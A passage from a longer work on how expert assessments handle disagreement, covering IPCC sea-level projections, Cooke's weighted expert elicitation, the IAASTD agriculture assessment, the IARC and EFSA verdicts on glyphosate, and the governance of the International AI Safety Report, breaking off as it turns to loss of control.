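Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist, and two colleagues studied the IPCC's documents and interviewed its authors about this decision. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) concludes that new observations were the main reason the earlier consensus broke down, as the IPCC's authors said, but that the way the work was organised made it harder to reach a new one. The writing teams had changed, and the 2007 report spread sea level over chapters on ice, oceans, past climates and projections, whereas the 2001 report had given it its own chapter.

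The IPCC's procedures did not require the authors to omit a number. For climate sensitivity, they showed the full spread of plausible values. Working Group II even gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in that range.

None of the people whom O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The study leaves open whether the IPCC authors were right not to force an agreement, or should have published the range of possible numbers and said that they disagreed. Some other scientists called the omission brave and others called it a serious error, according to a summary that O'Reilly (2009) prepared for a workshop of West Antarctic specialists. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, the climatologist Judith Curry (2012), a frequent critic of the IPCC, argued for including every plausible scenario, even back-of-the-envelope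 ones, with a rough judgement of its likelihood where possible. She criticised overconfidence in 2001 as well as the omission in 2007.

### The argument over "The Limits of Consensus"

Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist and long-standing IPCC author, had criticised the 2007 range in *Science* the year it appeared. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on the number attached to it. It also argued that once governments had accepted the basic science, they needed to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out.

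The environmental magazine Grist reprinted much of the article, including its comparison with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out nearly all chemical reactions on particle surfaces, which most researchers had discounted. A few scientists worried about the gap, but assessments played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The missing reactions turned out to have caused it. Oppenheimer and colleagues saw the same risk whenever the models behind a range all omit the same process, because the spread between the models then does not reflect uncertainty about that process. They suggested the IPCC could have filled the gap with evidence from past climates or with structured expert judgement. They also wanted more short special reports, perhaps by competing teams, and thought full assessments might not be needed more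 than once a decade.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group behind the range, replied with several of its authors in *A Closer Look at the IPCC Report* (2008). They called the criticism misleading because the summary openly stated what was missing. It said that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that the ice was too poorly understood to give a best estimate or an upper bound. It also noted that the seas had probably stood four to six metres higher about 125,000 years ago, mainly because the polar ice had retreated. The reply's most important point was that the critics had not shown how to calculate the missing contribution.

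Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that a number in a prominent table carries more weight than a caveat in the text. People were often citing 59 cm as the maximum sea-level rise, without qualification.

Solomon and her colleagues were right that the report included the caveats, and a panel can hardly publish a figure that its authors believe has no basis. But the table already included a figure that assumed ice flow would not change, and the authors had no evidence that this was more likely than an increase. They could have put the higher alternative in the same table. The claim that pressure for consensus caused the omission has less support, since the interviews that Oppenheimer himself later helped to analyse showed no such pressure.

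### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues, who include Oppenheimer and O'Reilly, see the 2007 decision as part of a pattern. They argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate rather than exaggerate, and call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. A false alarm also hurts them more than a missed danger does. In February 1992, for instance, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said that NASA would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

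The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar argument about West Antarctica itself. In 1978, John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the ice sheet. Hansen (2007) recalled that the scientists who called this warning alarmist were regarded as more authoritative than Mercer, although it was not obvious who was right.

Sea level is the best evidence for the thesis. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the seas rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published. His statement is closer to direct evidence of understatement, though it is one person's impression.

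Other evidence fits the thesis less well. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and its middle estimate for sea level was too high. The temperature projections in the next three reports were roughly right. On hurricanes, the 2007 report was slightly more alarming than a later review by ten experts with a wide range of views. The mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers was a dramatic error, but it came from Working Group II, and Brysse and colleagues focus mainly on Working Group I.

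The studies they rely on also cover few quantities, over short periods and with overlapping data, so they provide less independent evidence than one would expect from their number. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that projections could also lag behind events because the climate may respond to warming in sudden steps. For the ice sheets, a simpler explanation is enough. The IPCC relied on published models that lacked the processes that could make the ice flow faster, so even an author with no aversion to drama would have got a low number from them. Several of the 2007 authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. It will become clear only later this century whether 59 cm was too low as an upper end.

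### Cooke's classical model

When models omit an important process, a panel can still ask experts to estimate its effect. But experts give different answers, and some are much too sure of themselves. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who have shown in a test that they can judge their own uncertainty.

Each expert answers every question with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 10 cm, 30 cm and 90 cm thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a value below 10 cm, a 45 per cent chance of one between 10 and 30 cm, a 45 per cent chance of one between 30 and 90 cm, and a 5 per cent chance of a higher one.

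The test consists of calibration questions from the experts' own field. The organisers already know the answers or soon will. One question was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010. Few experts would know this figure by heart, but a good one should be able to give a sensible range.

The organisers then calculate two scores:

- **Statistical accuracy** measures whether the true answers fall into the expert's four intervals as often as they should. With 20 questions, about one answer should lie below the 5th percentile, nine on each side of the median within the range, and one above the 95th percentile. If *s* is the share of answers that fell into an interval and *p* the share that should have, the organisers add up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals and multiply the sum by twice the number of questions. A chi-square distribution with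 three degrees of freedom turns the result into a probability: how often an expert whose percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good.
- **Informativeness** measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question the organisers take an interval wide enough to hold all the experts' values and the true answer. If *r* is the share of that width which one of the expert's four intervals takes up, they add up *p* × ln(*p*/*r*). Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the whole width scores zero.

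An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The cut-off keeps experts from gaining by stating narrower ranges than they believe in, so they maximise their expected weight in the long run only by giving their honest opinion.

This invented example has three experts, 20 calibration questions and a cut-off of 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, the possible answers to every question run from 0 to 100, and each expert's median is always 50. The true answers vary.

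| Invented expert | 5th to 95th percentile | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40–60 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Ben | 20–80 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Carla | 47–53 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.21 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Carla's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true answers fell outside them when only a tenth should have. Ben's ranges are so wide that they contained every answer. Ana gets almost all the weight because her ranges are fairly narrow and about as reliable as she said.

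Suppose the organisers ask for the probability that an ice sheet will add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Ana says 4 per cent, Ben 20 per cent and Carla 0.1 per cent. The weighted average is 4.7 per cent, whereas equal weights would give 8 per cent. The organisers average the probabilities rather than the percentiles, because averaging percentiles can make the group look far more certain than its members are.

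### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) applied the method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. In early 2018 they held two-day workshops with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately. They estimated how much ice Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would gain from snowfall and lose through melting and discharge into the sea if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C by 2100. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

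The experts also estimated how likely bad outcomes were to occur together, such as extreme melting in Greenland when the discharge of ice there was already extreme. If such outcomes are linked, a very high total is more likely than if each ice sheet behaves independently. Including these links raised the estimates by about 15 per cent.

The experts answered 16 calibration questions. The team dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood a definition or a baseline, and only eight of the others passed the accuracy cut-off of 0.01. Their combined estimates for 2100 are given below, in centimetres above the level of 2000. The totals include other sources of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of seawater, taken from separate projections.

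| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total rise, median | Total rise, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 | 81 | 69 | 126 |
| 5°C | 51 | 178 | 111 | 238 |

With 5°C of warming, the experts' combined judgement gave a 5 per cent chance that the seas would rise by more than 2.38 metres. The experts disagreed about why West Antarctica had recently lost ice. Seven leaned towards natural variability, seven leaned towards outside causes such as global warming, and eight gave both equal weight. The team could still combine their judgements because the method needed only each expert's range, not agreement on an explanation.

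It is less clear how far to trust the upper tail. The calibration questions test whether glaciologists can judge their uncertainty about facts that can be checked now, and someone who does this well may still be wrong about an unprecedented event. The method's users reply that it has worked in hundreds of panels, and that weighted groups do better than unweighted ones on calibration questions held back for testing, but these tests cannot include outcomes in 2100.

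The experts had also read the same papers. A much-discussed 2016 study suggested that tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight once the ice shelves in front of them were gone, and Bamber and colleagues think such work probably raised the estimates. If the hypothesis is wrong, many of the experts will be wrong for the same reason, and weighting their answers differently cannot correct a shared error.

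Three percentiles also do not determine the shape of the distribution, and the choice of shape matters most for extreme values. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* shows that the Antarctic contribution inferred from experts' answers depends considerably on this choice. The experts' weights made less difference. Two of the eight experts had 58 per cent of the weight between them, but Bamber and colleagues report in their supplement that weighting the same eight equally would have raised the 95th percentile for 5°C only from 170 to 179 cm, before an adjustment for ice loss already under way.

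### The 2021 report and its storyline

In 2013 the IPCC included changes in ice flow in its projections of sea-level rise, but its table gave only a "likely" range. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise above this range, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. After journalists and bloggers took the top of the range for a worst case, Church, Clark and colleagues, who had written the sea-level chapter, explained in a letter to *Science* that it was not.

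Bamber and colleagues object that a likely range leaves out the outcomes that matter most to people who manage risks. In their results for 5°C of warming, the ice sheets add 112 cm to sea level at the 83rd percentile, where a likely range would end, and 178 cm at the 95th.

For the 2021 report, the IPCC's authors kept the likely range and drew a separate line for what might happen beyond it. The likely range includes only processes they could model with at least medium confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives this range for 2100 as 32 to 61 cm with low emissions and 55 to 90 cm with high emissions. The separate line shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" for very high emissions, in which ice shelves break up early and the ice behind them becomes unstable. It reaches 1.61 metres by 2100, the 83rd percentile of projections in which the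 authors had low confidence. Those projections drew partly on the judgements that Bamber and colleagues collected. The Summary for Policymakers, which governments approved line by line, says that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

A storyline describes how events could unfold without giving a probability that they will. This let the authors publish a number they could not have agreed to include in the likely range. The label "low-likelihood" is unfortunate, because the IPCC applies it both to outcomes whose probability is low and to outcomes whose probability nobody knows well, such as the fate of the ice sheet. A reader who takes the label literally will think the scientists found the risk to be small.

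The storyline is still an improvement on 2007. An engineer designing a sea wall could see from the 2007 table's heading that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, but the table had no figure above 59 cm to show how much they might add. The 2021 chart, which the scientists could produce without agreeing on the probability of a collapse, shows the extreme case next to the likely range, so the engineer can decide whether to build higher now or leave room to raise the wall later.

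## Genetically modified crops and glyphosate: assessments of agricultural technology that split

In 2007, the IPCC handled disagreement about the ice sheets by publishing a range with a gap in it, and no one withdrew. Around the end of that year, three biotechnology companies withdrew from an assessment of agriculture because they objected to its drafts and disagreed about what the assessment should cover. In 2015, two public bodies reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate. One called it a probable cause of cancer and the other called it an unlikely one, mainly because they had different rules for admitting and weighing evidence.

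### A bureau with Greenpeace and Syngenta on it

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) began with discussions at the World Bank with companies and campaign groups about genetically modified (GM) crops, according to its report *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009). In August 2002, the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began asking whether the world needed an assessment of agricultural science. Eleven consultations with more than 800 people followed. By the time governments launched the project in Nairobi in September 2004, its subject had grown to include hunger, poverty, rural livelihoods, health and the environment. It was to cover the previous 50 years and the period up to 2050.

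The director, Robert Watson, had chaired the IPCC and used it as a model, down to the line-by-line approval of the summaries. Governments elect the IPCC's whole Bureau, but they had only half of the 60 ordinary seats on this assessment's Bureau. International institutions had eight of the others, companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and producers' groups had six each, and consumer groups had four. The pesticide and seed company Syngenta, Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network all had seats. *The politics of global assessments* (Scoones, 2009), a study of the process that draws on about 30 interviews, quotes a co-chair on the early meetings: "No one trusted anyone else." One member kept walking out of them.

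The Bureau chose about 400 authors from people who had put themselves forward or been nominated by the interested groups. Authors were supposed to work as individuals, not representatives. Ian Scoones, who studies the politics of agricultural science, found the nominations "somewhat opaque". The process also favoured organised groups. The North American branch of the Pesticide Action Network, for example, used mailing lists and direct approaches to find sympathetic candidates. According to figures in *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (Scoones, 2008), 68 of the draft global report's 128 authors came from Europe or North America.

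Farmers hardly took part. La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, avoided such processes because it feared being co-opted, so NGOs spoke for small farmers without a formal mandate. Some industry and government participants complained that GM crops worried northern campaigners more than southern farmers, but Scoones points out that these participants had no better claim to know what those farmers thought.

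The drafts went online for two rounds of review, and anyone could comment. One author told Scoones that quite a few comments consisted only of "delete this sentence", and the authors had to guess the reason from the name of the organisation that sent them.

### The argument over models

The first big dispute was about how to describe the future. Watson and others wanted to compare several scenarios up to 2050, as an earlier assessment of ecosystems had done, but with more numbers. Economists at the International Food Policy Research Institute offered their model of agricultural production and trade, arguing that a well-tested model would give the assessment an objective basis.

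Critics thought the model's assumptions had settled too much in advance. One participant told Scoones that other models were better at showing who gained and lost, how women fared and what happened to ecosystems. Authors in the African group felt the scenarios had been imposed on them, because few of them had the expertise to build their own. NGOs wanted case studies of successful sustainable farming to count as evidence, and Greenpeace asked farmers and other NGOs to send some in.

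The Bureau had approved a chapter on possible futures but later agreed to replace it with simpler projections. This made the dispute easier to tolerate, but it also removed the assessment's main tool for discussing the coming decades, just as the argument about GM crops depended on what they might achieve in that time.

### Why the companies left

Many NGOs had joined the project fearing that it would serve as a front for GM crops, while a website funded by the biotechnology industry expected a scientific assessment of the crops. The Bureau avoided a direct confrontation by asking which combinations of technologies would help poor people in different places, instead of whether GM crops were good or bad. The disagreement then moved into the writing teams.

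The resulting text did not call for a ban. The executive summary of the synthesis report cited yield gains of 10 to 33 per cent for some GM crops in some places and declines in others. It favoured directing biotechnology research at local priorities that the public had helped to choose. The summary for sub-Saharan Africa was less favourable, calling some uses of genetic engineering "hotly contested" and listing contamination of farmers' saved seed and threats to biodiversity among the key concerns.

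In January 2008, Adam (2008) reported in the *Guardian* that Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF had resigned from the assessment. CropLife International, the industry's trade body, said the reason was that its members could not get their perspectives into the drafts. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist and one of the five people who first wrote the synthesis report's text on biotechnology, explained in *New Scientist* why she left. She accused the assessment of blatantly disregarding the benefits of existing technologies and the potential of new ones. She also thought it had failed to separate the participants' perceptions from the scientific facts, writing that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis".

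Angelika Hilbeck, an ecologist at ETH Zurich who was on the same team of five, gave a very different account. In *The row over the IAASTD report*, she argued that factual mistakes are easy to correct and that the companies had had more than three years to correct them. She could not remember a single discussion with Keith, who had promised drafts but not delivered them. Hilbeck learned of the objections from the magazine. Watson said he was very disappointed and, according to the French newsletter Inf'OGM, offered to discuss the text if the companies could show that it was biased.

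Hilbeck thought the companies' real grievance was that the authors refused to repeat the companies' promises. By her account, six countries grew 98 per cent of GM crops about twenty years after the crops were commercialised, and almost two-thirds of the total was herbicide-tolerant soybeans. She had seen first-hand a project to develop insect-resistant maize for East Africa, and ten years later farmers were still waiting for the maize.

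These replies answer the charge of ignoring evidence better than the charge of ignoring the technology's potential. A poor record in Africa up to 2008 is a reason to doubt the companies' forecasts, but it does not show what the technology could do by 2050. The companies could not show that either, since most of the benefits they wanted counted had not happened yet. Much of the argument was therefore about how much weight an assessment should give to plausible but unobserved benefits, a question that more field data from 2008 would not have settled.

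The World Bank's own evaluators later agreed with the companies on this point. Their *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010) found that the assessment had underestimated new technologies for such a long period. They thought the studies cited in the reports supported a mixture of approaches, but the overall message had "an undercurrent against new technology". They rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". An earlier evaluation had rated it "satisfactory", but in its survey, the authors judged the quality of their own reports. The Bank was not a neutral judge because it had convened and helped to fund the project, though that would seem to give it a reason to be generous.

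Scoones attributes the trouble to framing, the choice of which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. The companies mainly asked how technology could raise yields. Many other participants also asked who would own the seeds, whether countries could regulate them and whether poor farmers would benefit. People can agree on every yield figure and still disagree about how much corporate control matters. The project's guidelines called for neutral, objective reports, and Scoones found no procedure for bringing such disputes into the open. He wants assessments to set out rival framings and values explicitly, and to accept that agreement may sometimes be undesirable.

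He has little sympathy for Keith and calls her appeal to scientific facts naive. Yet both disliked how the report blended everything into a text that enough people could accept. She wanted it to highlight the differences between facts and perceptions, and he wanted it to show where the participants' assumptions clashed.

### Reservations with a name on them

Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. Fifty-eight approved the global summary, including the United Kingdom, which did so some weeks after the meeting. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it, and the IAASTD printed their reservations in an annex.

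The three governments also had reservations about the executive summary of the synthesis report. Australia said in IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary* that it could not agree with every assertion and option. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of some points, and the United States declined to give an unqualified endorsement. All three still called the work useful or valuable.

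NGOs suspected that GM crops were the real reason for the objections, and they were certainly one reason, because the United States specifically objected to the treatment of modern biotechnology. Although China approved the global summary, it joined the United States in calling the executive summary's entire biotechnology section unbalanced and incomplete. But the United States also proposed different sentences on intellectual property and the benefits of opening agricultural markets, and Canada backed one of its changes on trade.

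The annex lists which government objected to which passage, which is more detail than an IPCC summary usually gives. The companies had seats on the Bureau and could nominate authors, but only governments could approve the summaries and have their reservations recorded in the annex. A company that wanted to dissociate itself publicly from the text had to do so outside the report, and resigning attracted more attention than a footnote would have.

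*Nature* criticised the companies for leaving but thought their departure damaged the assessment's credibility. Hilbeck believed it might have made the assessment more credible to people who had expected industry to control it. Neither effect seems to have made much difference to policy. Two years later, the World Bank judged the assessment's impact modest at best internationally and negligible within countries.

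### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Farmers mostly spray the soybeans in Hilbeck's figures with glyphosate, which Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974. It became the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, brought 17 experts to Lyon to review glyphosate and four other pesticides. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans".

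In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". EFSA was reviewing glyphosate because the European Union had to decide whether to renew its approval. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment had drafted the evaluation, and all but one of the national experts who discussed the evaluation agreed with the conclusion.

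No faction had left either body. Each had followed its own procedure, which makes it possible to trace where their paths separated.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is the probability that it will do so at a given exposure. Bleach is a hazard wherever it is kept, but locking it in a cupboard makes the risk to a child much smaller.

IARC classifies hazards by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how many cancers they cause. Glyphosate's category, 2A, also includes red meat and night shift work. Processed meat is in the top category with tobacco, although smoking kills far more people. EFSA also had to consider exposure, and it set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person.

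Many commentators have explained the conflict by saying that IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer, while EFSA asked whether it does so at realistic doses. This explanation fits quite well with another UN verdict from May 2016, when a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. That finding is compatible with IARC's classification.

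The distinction between hazard and risk explains EFSA's disagreement with IARC less well, because EFSA also assessed hazard. Under European law, regulators normally cannot approve a pesticide ingredient that the EU classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless exposure is negligible. EFSA therefore had to judge whether the evidence supported classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. It concluded that the evidence did not, so the two bodies disagreed about the hazard itself.

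### Which studies count

IARC uses only studies that are publicly available in enough detail for its experts to judge them. Regulators also receive safety studies that manufacturers have to pay for, and in 2015 most of the full reports on glyphosate were confidential. A review by Helmut Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, had just summarised 14 long-term studies in rats and mice. IARC's experts found too little information in the article and its supplement to evaluate several of these studies, but EFSA had the full reports.

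There are good arguments for both rules. Company studies follow international test guidelines, use large groups of animals and give regulators the results for each animal. But the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and has an interest in the result, and outside scientists cannot check reports that are kept confidential. Other scientists can examine and criticize academic studies, but many of these studies are small, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings than negative ones.

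The choice of studies can have a large effect. In 2019, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the evidence that IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had reached a conclusion similar to EFSA's, used to assess whether glyphosate damages genetic material. The agency had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of which were negative. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, and 70 per cent of its tests were positive. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. His count shows a large gap between the two sets of studies, but not how much of it came from sponsors' influence, journals' preference for positive results or differences in what the laboratories tested. Assessors of AI face the same difficulty when they rely on developers' evidence.

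The laboratories often tested different substances. Farmers spray products that combine glyphosate with other chemicals, including surfactants that help it get into leaves, and some of these are more toxic than glyphosate. IARC considered studies of both glyphosate and the products. EFSA concentrated on pure glyphosate because the EU assesses the active substance centrally and leaves the products to its member states. EFSA suggested that other ingredients might explain the genetic damage in some studies of products. In 2016 the EU banned one such ingredient, a surfactant called POE-tallowamine, from glyphosate products.

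In principle, then, a product could be carcinogenic even if glyphosate alone was not. This possibility does not reconcile the two verdicts, because IARC's experts considered the evidence of genetic damage strong for pure glyphosate as well as for the products.

Studies of people could not separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the products that contain it, because people are exposed to the products. IARC found "limited" evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, while EFSA called the evidence "very limited". Several studies that compared patients with healthy people had found a link, but a large study that followed American pesticide users over time had not. In 2018, an update of the American study with more than 54,000 participants again found no overall link. A 2019 analysis that combined this update with earlier studies estimated that the most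 exposed people had a 41 per cent higher risk.

### The same mice, two readings

Even with the same data in front of them, the two bodies could disagree. In a 1983 study for Monsanto, male mice ate feed with different amounts of glyphosate for two years, and some developed kidney tumours:

| Glyphosate in feed | Mice examined | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 0 |
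| 0.5% | 50 | 1 |
| 3% | 50 | 3 |

One test compares each treated group with the untreated one. If glyphosate had no effect, at least three of the four tumours would fall in the top-dose group by chance about 32 per cent of the time, so this comparison gives no reason for concern. Another test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. A trend at least this strong would arise by chance about 3.4 per cent of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

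IARC's experts relied on the trend. Under IARC's rules, an increase in tumours in two independent studies of one species can be enough for "sufficient evidence" in animals. The experts found a second trend, for a cancer of the blood vessels, in another mouse study. The German institute had at first relied on comparisons between pairs of groups. After IARC's verdict it also looked at the trends and accepted that several were statistically significant, but it did not think glyphosate had caused the tumours. The tumour rates were within the range seen in untreated mice in other experiments, and the other studies did not show a consistent pattern. The mice on the highest dose also ate almost five grams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, nearly five times the maximum that test guidelines normally require.

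In an open letter that November, 96 scientists led by Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's group, accused EFSA of explaining away real effects. In late March, days after IARC's verdict, Portier had signed a contract to consult for lawyers who sued Monsanto. The scientists argued that the untreated mice in the same experiment are the best comparison, and that mice from other laboratories and years are a poor substitute. EFSA's defenders could reply that anyone who tests dozens of tumour types in 14 studies will find some trends by chance. The two sides have calculated the expected number of chance trends differently.

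In 2017, José Tarazona and other EFSA scientists published a comparison of the two assessments. They attributed the difference partly to the studies each body had used and partly to the methods for evaluating them. This explanation is more useful than the distinction between hazard and risk because it identifies choices that outsiders can examine.

### Europe looks again

The European Chemicals Agency, which advises on hazard classifications, decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The EU then renewed glyphosate's approval for five years. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled refusals by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to release parts of companies' glyphosate studies. Since 2021 EU law has required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit with their applications.

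France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly drafted the next evaluation. In 2022, the European Chemicals Agency again decided not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. In July 2023, EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern", though it listed several gaps in the data. Member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the European Commission itself extended the approval until December 2033.

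The evidence on both sides has since changed. In late 2025, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that found glyphosate safe. Emails released in American lawsuits had suggested that Monsanto employees helped write it without being named as authors, and its conclusions about cancer were based on the company's unpublished studies. EFSA had the underlying studies and did not depend on the review, but the review had misled people who cited it as an independent opinion.

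In June 2025, researchers led by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a two-year study in which rats received either pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products, starting before birth. They reported more tumours of several kinds in treated rats, some of them at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, the EU's acceptable daily intake. Because the study is public and covers both the commercial products and a dose that regulators consider safe, an assessor who rejects its conclusion has to explain what is wrong with the experiment or with how the researchers counted and compared the tumours.

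## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Unlike an IPCC summary, it does not need any government's approval. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording, so a dispute between contributors cannot hold up publication. But he cannot settle how likely a disaster is by choosing the wording. Experts hold opposite views on some risks, and the report's writers have had to find other ways to write about those.

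### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

Governments commissioned the report at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which focused on extreme risks from the most capable systems. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes this focus as a complement to work on wider social questions at the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, drew a comparison with climate change, where experience suggests that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. It thought the project had achieved a great deal in a short time.

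Three editions have appeared so far:

| Edition | Published | Summit it was written for | Experts involved | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second report | February 2026 | Delhi | more than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

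The authors also published two shorter "key updates" in late 2025. By early December 2026, neither a third edition nor another update had followed.

The authors have more or less met the deadlines set by the summits. The first full report was due in the last quarter of 2024 and came out a few weeks late, but still in time for the Paris summit. By comparison, the IPCC's governments have argued about publication dates since 2024. The second edition of the AI report is long, with 220 pages and 1,451 references according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an analysis by BISI, another British think tank.

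### The chair's powers and the panel's rights

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) is a short list of principles and procedures for producing the report. Each nation at the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and so does the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio, who chairs the report, also chairs these meetings.

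The chair alone makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, prominent researchers who guide the writers. The British government provides much of the secretariat, which keeps the project on schedule and collects the panel's comments. According to Bengio, the government agreed that the scientists would have complete independence.

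The principles require each report to say clearly where experts agree, and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". This duty concerns disagreement in the field. For disagreement within the panel there is a separate procedure:

1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content.
2. If members still differ after the panel has met, the chair decides.
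3. The panel receives a near-final version of the report.
4. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member cannot block a sentence but can publicly dissent from it. This avoids the main weakness of unanimity, but it makes the report's content depend on one person's judgement.

Only the panel has the right to a note, even though some of the sharpest disagreements are among the writers and senior advisers. The senior advisers to all three editions include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such warnings. If either thinks a passage is badly wrong about the risk, he has to persuade the writers or say so elsewhere.

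The procedures also covered only the interim report and the first full one, and the government said it would review them before any further reports. In November 2025, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) described the panel's role more narrowly, stating that it had "provided technical feedback only". The 2026 report used the same words.

The writers also decide which evidence is good enough to cite. For the interim report, Bengio and his co-authors said a high-quality source should be original, engage with the existing literature, answer objections in good faith, explain its methods and their limits, and have been influential in the scientific community. The last criterion is awkward in such a young field, because a paper from last month cannot have had much influence yet, and a paper that contradicts the prevailing view may never have much.

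### The page of differing views

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" just before its glossary. The page contains two notes, both by the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first note, Seoighe objected that the general tone was excessively negative. The report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought a reader could still conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democracy, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also considered it a significant omission that the report did not discuss human rights assessments, which could reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys an AI system.

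Neither note disputes a factual finding or the probability of a risk. The other 31 panel members added no note, though the contributors as a group wrote that they disagreed on major questions. The formal procedure therefore captured very little of the acknowledged disagreement. Some members may have obtained the changes they wanted earlier in the process, and others, as government nominees, may have been reluctant to put an objection in print.

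The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no such page. Seoighe stayed on the panel, and the 2025 edition partly met his first objection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says near the beginning that most applications of AI help people and organisations. Its key findings end with a paragraph that warns against fatalism and stresses that people's choices will determine what happens. The reports did less to meet his second request. They still do not recommend policies, and the 2026 edition dropped several social issues that earlier editions had covered.

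### Loss of control and the pace of progress in three editions

Two questions divide the experts more than most others: how quickly AI will improve, and whether people could lose control of it. The authors' answers have changed less than the technology has:

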